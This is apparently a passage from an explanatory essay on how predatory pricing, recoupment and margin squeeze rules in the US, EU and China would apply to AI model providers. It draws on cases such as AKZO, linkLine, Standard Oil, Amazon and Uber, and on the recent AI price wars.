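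The invented provider would be fairly safe. If the judge used average variable cost, the case would fail, because the provider's price of $4 per million tokens is above its average variable cost of $2. If the judge accepted long-run average incremental cost, which is $5, the price would be $1 below cost on every million tokens, or $500 million over the year. The plaintiff would then have to show that the provider was likely to earn back more than $500 million, plus interest, by overcharging later.

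A provider that gave away 60% of its tokens, for an average price of $1.60, would face more legal risk. Its revenue would fall $200 million a year short of the cost of running the model alone, but the plaintiff would still have to prove recoupment.

### The European Union

EU law is harsher on low prices but applies to fewer companies. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bars companies from abusing a dominant position, so a company without one may sell at a loss for as long as its investors will cover the losses. Officials don't have to show that a dominant company could recoup its losses.

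The basic rules come from *AKZO v Commission* (1991). AKZO, a Dutch chemicals group, was dominant in organic peroxides, which plastics makers use and which some millers added to flour. When a small British supplier of flour additives began selling to plastics makers, AKZO threatened it and then undercut it in flour additives. The EU's Court of Justice divided prices into three ranges, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) restate:

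- A price below average variable cost is predatory. Each sale loses money, so the law assumes that the company's only aim is to eliminate competitors.
- A price between average variable cost and average total cost is predatory if it is part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition.
- A price above average total cost is not predatory.

In *Tetra Pak II* (1996), the Court of Justice confirmed that officials need not prove recoupment, and that a company can break the law in a market it does not dominate. Tetra Pak had close to a monopoly in cartons for long-life drinks, and it sold ordinary cartons below cost. Many customers bought both kinds, and Tetra Pak's competitors were active in both markets.

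This part of the ruling might matter more for AI than the rule on recoupment. The EU courts have accepted that Google is dominant in internet search. If Google priced its AI services below cost, officials might not need to show that it was dominant in AI. They could argue that the two markets are closely linked, because many people use both services and some AI companies now compete with Google in search. They would also have to show that Google's position in search gave it an advantage in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older monopoly of this kind, so officials bringing a case against either company would probably have to show that it was dominant in AI.

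*France Télécom* (2009) concerned a subsidiary that had sold broadband subscriptions below cost. The company argued that it could never have recouped its losses. The Court of Justice held that this was no defence, though officials may consider the chance of recoupment. The Commission had spread some of the subsidiary's costs over a longer period instead of counting them when they were incurred. Officials would have to decide whether to treat the cost of training an AI model the same way.

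In *Post Danmark* (2012), the Danish postal company had won a competitor's business delivering advertising leaflets for a large supermarket group. Its price covered the extra cost of the work but not a full share of the company's overheads. The Court of Justice held that the price was not abusive merely because it was below average total cost.

*Qualcomm*, which the EU's General Court decided in 2024, shows how narrow a predatory pricing case can be. The Commission accused Qualcomm of selling some of its mobile device chips below cost to keep a small competitor from establishing itself. It compared price with cost separately for each chip and for each of two important customers. Qualcomm's profits elsewhere did not help it, and the Commission did not have to show that the sales covered a large part of the market.

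A company that priced its AI services in the same way could not rely on a healthy overall margin as a defence. An investigator could look only at heavy users' $200 subscriptions, or at the price offered to one large customer. If Anthropic or OpenAI were dominant, the subscription tests described earlier would be much more damaging to it than one would expect from its total revenue and spending.

#### Applying the 2026 Guidelines

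The Guidelines appeared on 3 September 2026 and took effect in October. They do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission is likely to argue. The invented provider's price of $4 is between its variable and total cost, so if the Commission has shown that the provider is dominant, the case depends on whether it planned to exclude competitors.

Officials can use direct evidence of such a plan, including emails, presentations and threats. They can also infer one from how long the low prices lasted, how large the sales were, and whether the company aimed the prices at particular customers. An internal message about making a competitor's subscriptions impossible to sustain would be much stronger evidence than one about winning more programmers, which would prove little because every seller wants more customers.

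The Commission may also use average avoidable cost instead of average variable cost, and long-run average incremental cost instead of average total cost. This choice can decide a case, because a price of $5.50 would be below the provider's total cost of $6 but above its incremental cost of $5. Officials could still challenge the $5 figure by asking whether the company would have paid for its shared research without the model, since any part it would not have paid for belongs in the incremental cost.

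At the lower end, whether a price is below cost depends on which tokens are counted. A price of $2.50 would cover the provider's average variable cost but not the avoidable cost of the tokens it served on rented computing. The European Commission says that if a company adds capacity in order to engage in predatory pricing, the cost of that capacity should count.

Officials normally use the company's own costs, even if a competitor could not match them. If an investor sold the provider cheap computing, officials would count what the provider paid, so its price of $4 would avoid the strictest rule. The Guidelines make some allowance for opportunity cost, the profit a company gives up by not putting an asset to its most profitable alternative use. That might matter for Google, which could rent its chips to other companies instead of running its own models on them.

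The period over which price and cost are compared also matters. When running costs fall as fast as they have in AI, a price can be below cost over the first month but above it over the year. The Commission's choice of period can depend on how often the company sets its prices and when it competes for customers. If an AI company sets a price when it launches a model and keeps it until the next launch, the time between launches would be a sensible period to test.

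Average total cost is harder to estimate than average variable cost. The Commission uses a dominant company's own costs partly so that the company can tell in advance whether its prices are legal. But the invented provider cannot know its average total cost on launch day, because it depends on how long the model sells. Its price of $4 could be safe if the model sold for two years but need a defence if a competitor overtook it after six months.

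#### The dispute over presumptions

The Commission's 2024 draft of the Guidelines would have let officials presume that five types of conduct, including predatory pricing and margin squeeze, harm competition, and left the company to prove otherwise. The draft drew heavy criticism. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) describes the final version as a compromise. The final Guidelines use a sliding scale, so officials need less evidence about a particular case if that type of conduct usually harms competition.

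The law on predatory pricing appears to have softened little. Showing that a price meets the test also shows that it distorts competition. According to the European Commission, no dominant company has yet persuaded the EU courts that its predatory prices left competition unharmed. The company can still try to justify its price, for example by showing that it needed to clear obsolete stock. But it cannot excuse the price just because it matched a smaller rival's, so a dominant AI company could not defend a loss-making price on the grounds that DeepSeek's prices were as low.

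Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, welcomes the clearer rules but thinks they leave officials too much freedom. For example, Abbott objects that the burden of proof can pass to a company before officials have shown that consumers are likely to suffer. Abbott has also warned that aggressive enforcement could lead dominant companies to raise prices, reduce discounts or drop useful investments. The American justices had the same fear when they ruled against Liggett.

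The criticism is weaker for prices than for other conduct, because the Commission must normally compare a price with a cost before it can act. The Commission also does not act against prices above total cost. These limits protect AI companies less than they seem to, because the companies' public figures suggest that many of their prices are above the cost of inference but may be below total cost, the range in which a company's intentions matter most. A dominant AI company might raise a harmless price because it could not be sure how a court would interpret its emails.

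### China

China has three relevant statutes. The most recently revised, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, does little to restrict a company that chooses its own low price. The 1993 version forbade companies to sell below cost to push out competitors, but legislators removed that rule in 2017. The current version, in force since 15 October 2025, forbids online platforms to make their merchants sell below cost. That rule could apply to an AI company that ran an app store and forced developers to sell at a loss, but it would not apply to the invented provider, which sets only its own price.

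The Price Law, in force since 1998, comes closer. It forbids any company, dominant or not, to sell below cost in order to exclude competitors or monopolise a market, with exceptions such as perishable or surplus stock. The planning ministry's 1999 rules counted management, financing and selling expenses as part of cost. By that method, an official might put the provider's cost well above its $2 running cost, and perhaps above its $4 price, but would still have to show that the provider meant to exclude competitors. In July 2025 the government proposed amendments to clarify when a below-cost price is illegal, as part of a campaign against destructive price wars.

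The Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits only dominant companies from selling below cost without a good reason. Under the market regulator's 2023 rules, officials look mainly at average variable cost and accept a temporary promotion of a new product as a good reason. The invented provider would therefore be safe at $4, and perhaps even at $1.60 for a while after launch.

The table applies the main tests to the provider's average price, on the assumption that it is powerful enough for each law to apply.

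| Average price per million tokens | United States, Sherman Act | European Union, Article 102 | China, Anti-Monopoly Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | Illegal if recoupment is sufficiently likely | Predatory | Illegal without a good reason |
| $4 | Legal if the court uses average variable cost | Predatory if part of a plan to exclude | Probably legal |
| $6.50 | Legal | Not predatory | Legal |

The $1.60 row averages free and paid use. If officials tested free accounts alone, the price would be zero, and the result could be quite different.

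### Margin squeeze

An AI company can also hurt competitors that buy from it. Suppose the invented provider sells tokens to other companies at $4 per million and also sells its own writing tool for $20 a month. A rival sells a similar tool that runs on the provider's model. One of the rival's customers uses 10 million tokens a month, which cost the rival $40. If the rival matches the $20 price, it loses $20 on that customer before paying for staff, software or marketing. The provider spends $20 running the model for a customer with the same usage, so its $20 price covers that cost.

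In what lawyers call a margin squeeze or price squeeze, a provider charges competitors so much for its model, and customers so little for its own tool, that no competitor can survive on the difference. The provider can do this without selling the tool below its running cost.

#### Margin squeeze in EU law

EU law treats a margin squeeze as a separate kind of abuse. The provider must be dominant in selling the model but need not be dominant in the market for writing tools. Neither price has to be illegal by itself, and recoupment is again irrelevant. Officials ask whether the provider's own tool could make a profit if it had to buy tokens at the price competitors pay. In this example, the tool sells for $20 and its tokens would cost $40, so it would fail the test on token costs alone.

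The answer could change if the test covered more customers. Suppose the rival has ten customers who each pay $20 a month. Nine use 2 million tokens each and one uses 10 million, for a total of 28 million. The rival takes in $200 and pays $112 for tokens, which leaves $88, or $8.80 per customer, for other costs. A tool as efficient as the provider's could survive if those costs were $5 per customer but not if they were $10. The European Commission may test customers separately or together, though in past margin squeeze cases it has combined the products that a competitor could offer.

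Flat subscriptions make very large margin squeezes possible. If a rival matched the $200 Claude subscription but bought tokens at developers' prices, a customer who used the whole allowance could cost it about $8,000 a month, a loss of about $7,800. Most customers use far less, and a rival that buys many tokens may negotiate a discount, so the average loss would be much smaller and might be zero.

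The rival could also switch to another model, perhaps an open-weight one. That would not automatically defeat its case, because the provider's model doesn't have to be indispensable. But the less the rival needs the model, the less likely the squeeze is to drive it out.

EU law can give a dominant AI provider an odd incentive not to sell to its competitors. The law generally requires a dominant company to supply competitors only if they cannot do without its product. A provider that never sold its model to makers of writing tools might therefore be acting legally, while one that sold it to them at a high price could be breaking the law.

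#### The American rule

American law removed this difference by making both kinds of conduct legal in most cases. The leading ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. linkLine Communications, Inc.* (2009). AT&T owned most of the lines that connected Californian homes to the telephone network. Four small internet providers rented access to those lines to sell broadband in competition with AT&T. They complained that AT&T charged them a high wholesale price while charging its own customers a low retail price.

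The Court considered the two prices separately. Antitrust law did not require AT&T to sell access to its competitors, so it did not require a favourable wholesale price either. The retail price could be illegal only if it was below cost and AT&T was likely to recoup its losses. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that plaintiffs could not take two failed claims and "alchemize them into a new form of antitrust liability". The result would be the same even if the wholesale price were higher than the retail price, as it is for the rival's heavy user.

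The majority worried that judges would otherwise have to supervise two prices at once and decide what margin was fair. The ruling ended a 1945 standard under which a monopolist might have to leave its competitors a fair margin, according to *Pacific Bell v. linkLine*, an account by the law firm WilmerHale. Four justices agreed with the outcome but thought the Court should not have ruled on price squeezes in general, because the internet providers had already given up that argument.

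The maker of the writing tool would probably lose in the United States. The provider's $20 retail price is equal to its average variable cost, not below it. If a court included the cost of developing the model, the provider's cost would rise to $60, but the maker would still have to show that the provider was likely to recoup its losses.

The rival could instead argue that antitrust law required the provider to sell it the model. According to WilmerHale, such duties are probably rare. The best-known example, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), involved a ski company that stopped offering a joint ticket with a smaller competitor after years of doing so. A provider that had sold its model to a rival for years and then raised the price beyond what the rival could pay would look somewhat similar. AT&T's situation was different because a regulator had ordered it to sell access to its lines.

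### Whether any AI provider is dominant

By the end of 2025, no competition authority was publicly known to have found a company dominant in the supply of AI models or to have brought a predatory pricing case against one. None of the decisions that the Commission cites in the predatory pricing chapter of its 2026 Guidelines concerns AI. Investigations often start in secret, so there may have been complaints that aren't public.

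Judging by market shares, a European case would probably be difficult. According to White & Case, the Commission now considers dominance generally unlikely below a 40% market share, though it can make exceptions, for example when customers depend on the company. OpenAI has an estimated 34% of the market for running language models. But shares depend on how officials define the market. A company with a third of all language model use might have a much larger share of consumer chatbots or of tools for programmers.

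Officials could instead argue that the four largest providers are dominant together, since they make about 81% of sales. They would have to show that the companies act as one, for example by quietly following each other's prices. White & Case notes that the Commission has rarely brought such cases. OpenAI also recently undercut Anthropic, which suggests that the companies are not acting as one.

Defining the market more broadly would help AI providers. If officials decided that AI and human translators compete in the same market, translation agencies and freelancers would count as competitors, but an AI company's share of the market would be smaller. The company would therefore be less likely to count as dominant when its low prices affected the most people.

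Even if the company were dominant, EU officials would usually judge its low prices by asking whether they could exclude an equally efficient competitor. The translators at Canada's bureau could not come close to a machine's cost for routine text. A price above the AI company's total cost would be legal however many translators it put out of work. The bureau's staff would have even less protection than freelancers, because EU competition law treats employees as part of the organisation they work for, not as competitors.

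## Whether early losses can be earned back

American courts rarely condemn a low price unless the seller could earn its losses back. Predatory pricing also makes business sense only if the later profit is worth more than the losses.

### How much a company must recover

Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, so the company has to discount it. At a discount rate of 10%, $1.10 received a year from now has a present value of $1. The later profit is also uncertain, so the company has to multiply it by the chance of getting it. Recoupment is worthwhile if:

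chance of success × present value of extra profit > present value of losses

Only extra profit counts, meaning profit above what the company would have earned in ordinary competition.

Suppose an AI company loses $5 billion a year for three years. At a 10% discount rate, with each year's loss or profit counted at year-end, the losses have a present value of $12.4 billion. If the company then overcharges customers for five years, each dollar of extra annual profit has a present value of $2.85, so it needs about $4.4 billion a year in extra profit to break even. Less favourable assumptions raise that figure quickly.

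| Chance of success | Years before new rivals end the extra profit | Extra profit needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Five | $4.4 billion |
| Even odds | Five | $8.7 billion |
| Certain | Two | $9.5 billion |
| Even odds | Two | $19.1 billion |

A company that took its losses while the market was small could recover them with a modest overcharge once the market was large. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and $4.4 billion is about 6% of that. If new rivals arrived after two years, the overcharge would have to be about 14% of revenue.

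It is harder to say how much of an AI company's loss belongs in this calculation. If all of OpenAI's $20.9 billion operating loss in 2025 counted, the company would need about $5.5 billion of extra profit in each of the next five years to earn it back. But much of that money went into research, which OpenAI might have paid for even without any hope of driving out competitors.

### Why McGee thought predation rarely paid

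The classic argument that predatory pricing is a bad investment comes from John McGee's *Predatory Price Cutting* (1958), a study of the Standard Oil Company. McGee's colleague Aaron Director had predicted, on logic alone, that Standard Oil never systematically used the technique. McGee doubted this and went through more than 13,500 pages of trial record to check.

McGee came to agree that a company would do better to buy its competitors than to drive them out with low prices. To force a price down, a company must serve all the customers who come for the lower price. If it has 75% of the market, it sells three times as much as all its competitors together, and if their costs are equal, it loses about three times as much money. The competitors can close temporarily and reopen when the price goes up. Even if they go bankrupt, someone else can buy their plants and start production. By buying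 its competitors, the company would avoid the losses and could start charging monopoly prices at once.

Much of this applies to AI. A provider that gives its service away has to pay for the extra use, as OpenAI does for its free users. Another company can buy a failed competitor's chips and keep running its open-weight models.

Other parts of the argument apply less well to AI. McGee assumed that a company could legally buy its rivals, but competition authorities can now block such purchases. An idle refinery could still refine oil a year later, but an AI model may be obsolete by then, so a developer that stopped training to wait out a price war would have to catch up before it could compete again. McGee also thought that skilled staff were among the hardest assets to monopolise because they could reappear at a new competitor, but they can do so only if they stay in the profession.

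### Reputation and deep pockets

McGee's reasoning works best for a single market in which everyone knows everyone else's costs and intentions. Later economists studied markets in which some participants lack that knowledge.

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a company might fight one newcomer at a loss to discourage others. Suppose that driving a newcomer out of one town costs a company $100 million but protects only $30 million of its profit there. If the fight also scares newcomers away from four other towns where the company has $30 million of profit each to protect, it protects $150 million in total, $50 million more than it spent.

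The threat works only if newcomers are unsure whether the company cares only about profit. If they knew it did, they would expect it to give way in the last town, where it would have no later newcomers to deter. It would then have no reason to fight in the town before that, and so on back to the first. But if there is even a small chance that the company would fight no matter how much money it lost, a company that cares only about profit can gain by acting as if it would.

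An AI provider with a chatbot, a programming tool and a video generator could in theory protect all three by ruining a newcomer that competes with one of them. There is little sign that this has worked. China already had more than 200 large language models when its AI price war began in May 2024, according to state media figures cited by Fortune (2024), and Chinese companies have continued to release new ones. Low prices might have discouraged investors from funding other start-ups, but there is no way to measure how many were never founded as a result.

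Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein gave a different explanation in 1990, based on how companies borrow. An investor often can't tell whether a company is losing money because its managers are incompetent or because a competitor has cut prices. Investors protect themselves by cutting off funding to companies with poor results, which gives a richer competitor a reason to worsen a rival's results. *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) describes a similar case in Sacramento in the 1980s. A new cable television company had built a network and begun signing up customers when the existing monopolist slashed its prices. The newcomer's backers stopped funding it, and it left the market.

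This theory fits AI better. Google can pay for cheap AI out of its advertising profits, while many smaller developers need new money from investors to stay open. Low prices can also hurt the companies that rent out computing power. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports a Morgan Stanley warning about as much as $300 billion in bonds. The borrowers used the money to build data centres before they had tenants, and could struggle to repay it if token prices stay low.

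### Profiting without overcharging customers

The law professors Wansley and Weinstein describe how a start-up's founders and venture capitalists can profit from a price war even if the company never recoups its losses. The venture capitalists give the start-up enough money to sell below cost, so that it can drive out rivals and win a dominant share of the market. They and the founders then sell their shares to investors who believe that the company will eventually be able to overcharge its customers. If it never does, those investors bear the loss.

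Venture capitalists have good reason to try predatory pricing. Their funds typically last ten years, which gives a company about five or six years to grow before the fund must sell its stake. Most of their companies fail or grow modestly, so one or two must increase in value tenfold or more to make up for the rest. Selling below cost is a quick way to grow. A private company can also discuss its strategy with investors confidentially and hide its costs from competitors, who may wrongly conclude that it is more efficient than they are.

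AI companies have raised enormous sums from investors who could profit in this way. But Wansley and Weinstein developed their theory to explain companies such as Uber, which they say never had a better product or lower costs than its rivals. AI companies, by contrast, improve their models every few months, and the cost of a given level of performance falls quickly, so an investor can reasonably bet on that progress without expecting a monopoly.

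Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai now trade on stock exchanges, which lets early backers sell their shares but makes a secret price war harder. American public companies publish their results every quarter, and investors who have bet against them look for weaknesses. Managers can't reassure shareholders by explaining that the losses will ruin a competitor, because they would be admitting to a plan that may be illegal. Wansley and Weinstein therefore think the strategy is especially likely to fail around the time a company goes public. WeWork, which rented out office space, collapsed soon after it filed its prospectus.

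Anthropic's prospectus showed revenue well above the cost of running its models, so its early investors are not simply selling shares in a business that loses money on every customer. A large public company can still subsidise a product, however, because it can hide the losses among the results of its other businesses.

Wansley and Weinstein's theory weakens the U.S. Supreme Court's reassurance that customers simply get a bargain when a company never recoups its losses. By the time the losses prove unrecoverable, the company's early investors may have sold their shares at a profit, and its rivals may have closed.

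### Standard Oil and A&P

Herbert Hovenkamp, a law professor and prominent antitrust scholar, reviews more than a century of predatory pricing accusations in *The Oldest Antitrust Attacks on Low Prices* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026). He thinks the feared price rises mostly never came.

Standard Oil is the oldest of his examples. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, gave the traditional account at a workshop that the agency published as *Competition Snuffed Out* (2024). She said that when a rival entered a local market, Standard Oil cut its prices below cost, then raised them again once the rival had left. Hovenkamp agrees that the company cut prices but says it never raised them again. Gasoline prices rose only after the government broke up the company in 1911.

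Most of the Standard Oil rivals that left the market sold their businesses. According to McGee, Standard Oil had about 10% of American refining in 1870, and by 1879 it and its allies had more than 90%. It acquired more than 200 businesses, including 123 refineries, and often gave the former owners shares. McGee found little evidence that low prices had forced them to sell. Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, went back to the trial record because McGee's paper seemed to underlie the Supreme Court's scepticism about predatory pricing. Leslie (2012) also reconsiders McGee's account in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*.

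Even if Standard Oil's prices never rose, it might have been overcharging its customers. If refining became cheaper, the company could have kept savings that competition would have forced it to pass on.

This could easily happen in AI, where costs fall much faster. Suppose the running cost of the invented provider's model falls from $2 to 15 cents per million tokens, and the provider cuts its price from $4 to $1. Customers pay 75% less, but the provider now keeps 85 cents of each dollar after running costs, up from 50 cents. If competition would have pushed the price down to 50 cents per million tokens, the provider could be recovering its earlier losses while its prices fall, and anyone waiting for a price rise as proof of recoupment would miss it.

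The A&P grocery chain is a better example for Hovenkamp. In the 1930s, Congressman Wright Patman warned that chain stores would drive small grocers out of business and then raise prices. He helped write the Robinson-Patman Act, whose main target was A&P. But A&P's market share peaked at around 12%, and the company went bankrupt in 2015. Competitors kept entering the market, including Publix in 1930 and Albertsons in 1939, and grocery chains still have some of the lowest profit margins in American retail.

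A&P could sell cheaply because chains bought in bulk, sold their stock quickly and let customers serve themselves, so it didn't need to lose money to take business from independent grocers. Competition between the chains kept prices low for shoppers, but it didn't bring back the grocers who had already closed. If AI follows this pattern, customers will never face the price rise that critics fear, but the people whose work it replaced won't get their customers back.

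### Amazon

Khan's 2017 law review article, *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, argued that predatory pricing makes sense for an online platform. Investors had let Amazon put growth ahead of profit for years, and the company could recover its losses where a court was unlikely to look, such as on other products or from its suppliers.

At the FTC workshop, Stacy Mitchell of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns against corporate concentration, said that Amazon lost $3 billion in its first six years by selling books below cost, and that many bookshops closed. Amazon now sells half of all printed books in the United States. She also said that after the online shoe shop Zappos refused to sell itself to Amazon, Amazon began selling shoes at a loss. Zappos matched the discounts, lost money on every sale and eventually agreed to be bought. Amazon reportedly lost $150 million in the process,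 and may have lost another $100 million to force a sale of Diapers.com.

Amazon apparently used price wars to make Zappos and Diapers.com sell, which challenges McGee's view that buying a rival is an alternative to a price war. McGee had considered this tactic but thought a price war was unlikely to lower the purchase price by enough to cover the cost of the war. Judging whether Amazon's price wars did so would require knowing what the two companies would otherwise have sold for.

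There is some evidence that customers paid more after Amazon bought Diapers.com. Khan reports that about a year after the purchase, Amazon closed its discount programme for parents to new members, and later reduced the discounts. But parents could still buy nappies from supermarkets and other shops, which limited how much Amazon could charge.

Hovenkamp points out that the government's 2023 antitrust complaint against Amazon did not include Khan's allegations of predatory pricing. The omission is striking because Khan ran the FTC when it filed the complaint. But it is weak evidence that Amazon never recouped its losses, since government lawyers had good reason to avoid a claim that almost nobody wins. Khan and Hovenkamp also judge recoupment differently. Hovenkamp asks whether the price of the same product went up again, while Khan asks whether the company gained elsewhere.

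Mitchell thinks Amazon now earns back its losses as it makes them. Merchants who sell on its site paid it about $170 billion in fees in 2023, and she suspects the profits from those fees subsidise products Amazon sells below cost. She infers this from the gap between the profit analysts expect on the fees and the profit Amazon reports. The gap is some evidence for her view, but it doesn't show that any particular product loses money. Google or Microsoft could fund cheap AI from an older business in the same way and never need to raise the price.

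Airlines offer a clearer case of prices rising after a rival left. A speaker from the American Economic Liberties Project, another group that campaigns against monopolies, told the workshop about the Detroit–Philadelphia route in the 1990s. Northwest cut its fare to $49 and lost $10 million, according to the small airline Spirit's 1998 Senate testimony. After Spirit left the route, the fare rose to $460 one way.

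An airline can move planes to a profitable route fairly quickly, so McGee would have expected a competitor to appear. The reputation theory might explain why Spirit stayed away, since Northwest had just shown how it treated newcomers. But this account comes from Spirit, the airline that lost, and covers only one route.

### Uber and Lyft

Uber is the best-documented modern case and the one critics most often compare with AI. It raised about $24 billion from private investors and used the money to pay drivers more and charge passengers less. Its operating losses were $644 million in 2014, $1.3 billion in 2015 and at least $3 billion in each of the next three years. It first made an annual operating profit in 2023.

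Taxi companies suffered first, and several large ones went bankrupt. Ride-hailing apps' share of New York's combined taxi and ride-hailing market rose from 12% in January 2015 to 76% in February 2020. Wansley and Weinstein explain that city regulations fixed most taxi fares, so taxi companies couldn't match Uber's prices even briefly.

Uber never drove Lyft, which had its own venture capital, out of the market. Uber's share of the American ride-hailing market fell from more than 90% in early 2015 to about 76% in 2023, with Lyft holding the rest. Both companies still raised their prices. The average price of a ride rose 92% between January 2018 and July 2021, though a shortage of drivers caused part of the increase. A company may therefore be able to raise prices without a monopoly if its remaining competitor also wants to stop losing money.

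Chicago publishes data on individual trips, so researchers can check whether the increases lasted. *Some questions about Uber's "upfront" pricing* (2024), a draft essay, sampled one day every two months and found that the average fare was $11.40 from 2019 to the start of 2021 and $17.50 from then until August 2024. The average trip grew only 7% in distance and 9% in duration. General inflation accounts for less than half of the fare increase.

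Fares have continued to rise. Entrepreneur's *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year* (2026) reported that the average American fare rose 9.6% in 2025, to $23.66, and that 60% of surveyed customers had cut back. By the second quarter of 2026, Uber's average had reached $24.62, according to Gridwise, which collects trip records from drivers. Part of the increase came from passengers choosing more expensive types of ride, which made up 20% of Uber trips, up from 14% two years earlier.

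A higher fare doesn't necessarily mean that Uber is recovering its losses, because the extra money could go to drivers or insurers. The evidence on this is mixed:

- Gridwise found that drivers' average pay per trip reached a record $15.78 in the second quarter of 2026, up 7.6% in a year. Uber's own fee rose faster, by 14%, to $5.30.
- A drivers' union report, *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), says that Uber's share of the average Seattle fare rose from $4.69 in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024.
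- University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* describes a study of more than 1.5 million British trips, which found that changes to Uber's pricing had raised fares, reduced drivers' earnings and increased the company's share.
- Uber says that it keeps about 20% of American fares after insurance costs, and that this has not changed for years.

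Uber's operating profit rose from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $5.6 billion in 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Uber Technologies, Inc*, which compiles the company's official filings. Uber made another $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026).

By the test at the start of this section, though, Uber is still far from recouping its losses. Its operating losses from 2014 to 2018 and in 2021 and 2022, with 10% annual interest, were worth about $35 billion at the end of 2025. Its operating profits from 2023 to 2025, with the same interest, were worth about $10 billion. If Uber kept earning what it did in 2025, it would not recoup the losses until 2032. Including the losses from 2019 and 2020 would make that date later.

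This is only a rough guide, because some of the losses came from food delivery and self-driving cars rather than cheap rides, and some of the later profit would have existed under ordinary competition.

Uber's early backers made fortunes without waiting for the company to recover its losses. The venture capital firm Benchmark invested $9 million in 2011 and ended up with about $5.8 billion. Travis Kalanick, one of the founders, sold $1.4 billion of shares before the company went public. The public offering valued Uber at $82.4 billion, well below the $120 billion its bankers had once suggested, evidently because investors saw that the losses might be hard to recover.

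The taxi companies that survived until fares rose did not regain their old position. In 2022 some of them in New York agreed to let passengers book their taxis through Uber's app, which left them partly reliant on the company that had undercut them.

### The AI price wars

AI companies have been cutting prices against each other since 2024, which gives some indication of whether any of them could recoup their losses. In May of that year, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced a very low price for its Doubao models. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and the start-up Zhipu, now called Z.ai, also cut prices drastically, and a few companies made basic services free. In December, ByteDance cut the price of a model that interprets images by 85%. It said daily use of Doubao had grown 33-fold since May, according to The Star's *TikTok parent ByteDance intensifies China AI rivalry with 85% price cut* (2024).

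Prices began to rise in early 2026. Zhipu raised its subscription price by 30% in February, saying that it needed to spend more on computing. The Wire China reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent each raised their prices several times from late March, in one case fourfold. None of these companies had a monopoly and they still competed with one another, but demand had grown faster than the supply of computing.

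DeepSeek then started another price war. In May it announced a permanent 75% discount on its V4 model (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). The phone maker Xiaomi cut the price of one of its models by up to 99% (eWeek, *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China's AI Rivals to Slash Prices*).

DeepSeek withdrew the permanent discount after about three months. From 17 August, it charged 27 yuan (about $4) per million output tokens from V4 Pro at busy times, up from 6 yuan. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek不再白菜价*, calculates that some input tokens became 12 times as expensive. Prices at quieter times were half as high, and the chatbot remained free. DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate its computing resources more sensibly.

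This price rise looks more like the result of a shortage than recoupment. DeepSeek had not driven out its main competitors, and V4 Pro ranked only eighth or ninth among the world's models. Developers complained that it now cost as much as similar models, which is roughly what one would expect in a competitive market. But a sudden price rise can hurt customers even when nobody has a monopoly. A business that had planned its costs around the old price faced a bill more than four times as high for output at busy times.

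Meanwhile, American companies were cutting prices. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift*. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) attributed the cuts to customers leaving for cheaper Chinese models.

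American businesses on the spending platform Ramp paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down 41% from $1.15 in March. Roytburg reports that the drop reflects both price cuts and customers choosing simpler models. Only 3.6% of the businesses used open-source or Chinese models. These models may put little pressure on American prices, or American AI companies may have cut their prices enough to keep customers from leaving. OpenAI's finance chief boasted that Luna was cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models, which fits the second explanation.

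#### Open-weight models and the cost of staying ahead

Open-weight models make it very difficult to recoup losses on routine work. If every company that sold cheap translation or summaries went bankrupt, other companies could still run the models those companies had released. A surviving provider that charged much more than the cost of running one of those models would quickly lose customers. McGee's argument about the abandoned refinery applies even more strongly here, because any number of companies can use the same model at once.

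Running an open-weight model still requires chips. DeepSeek's price rise shows that such a model can become expensive when computing is scarce. A few companies that controlled most of the available chips could therefore overcharge for a while, even if the models were free.

The most advanced models are harder to match, because few companies could spend what OpenAI did on developing GPT-5. Even if competitors can cheaply match a leading model after six months, as Goldstein and Salib argue, a company that releases a better model every few months can stay six months ahead for years. Older models would limit the premium it could charge for its newest one, but not eliminate it. A premium of a few per cent could be enough to recover large early losses, though some of it would pay for the research that keeps the company ahead.

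Anthropic may already earn such a premium. In September 2026, Ramp's customers paid an average of 90 cents per million tokens for its models and 48 cents for OpenAI's. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, thought Anthropic probably had some pricing power but OpenAI's lower prices were reducing it. The premium would last longer if OpenAI or Google stopped building the most advanced models, or if the developers of open-weight models could no longer afford to train new ones. Existing open-weight models would remain available but would fall further behind each year.

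## Services given away for nothing

Giving a product away looks like the extreme case of selling below cost, yet many companies do it for years without driving anyone out of business. A company might charge nothing for at least five reasons:

- Another group pays. Commercial radio is free to listeners because advertisers pay for it.
- Users pay with something other than money, such as their attention or information about themselves.
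- The free version persuades some users to buy a better one.
- The product makes a different business more profitable, as free parking does for a supermarket.
- The company wants to drive out its rivals or keep new ones from starting.

Only the last reason is predatory. One way to identify it is to ask whether the company would still expect to gain from the offer if every rival stayed in the market for good. If it would, predation isn't needed to explain the offer. Otherwise, the company is probably counting on its rivals leaving. Competition lawyers call a version of this the no-economic-sense test.

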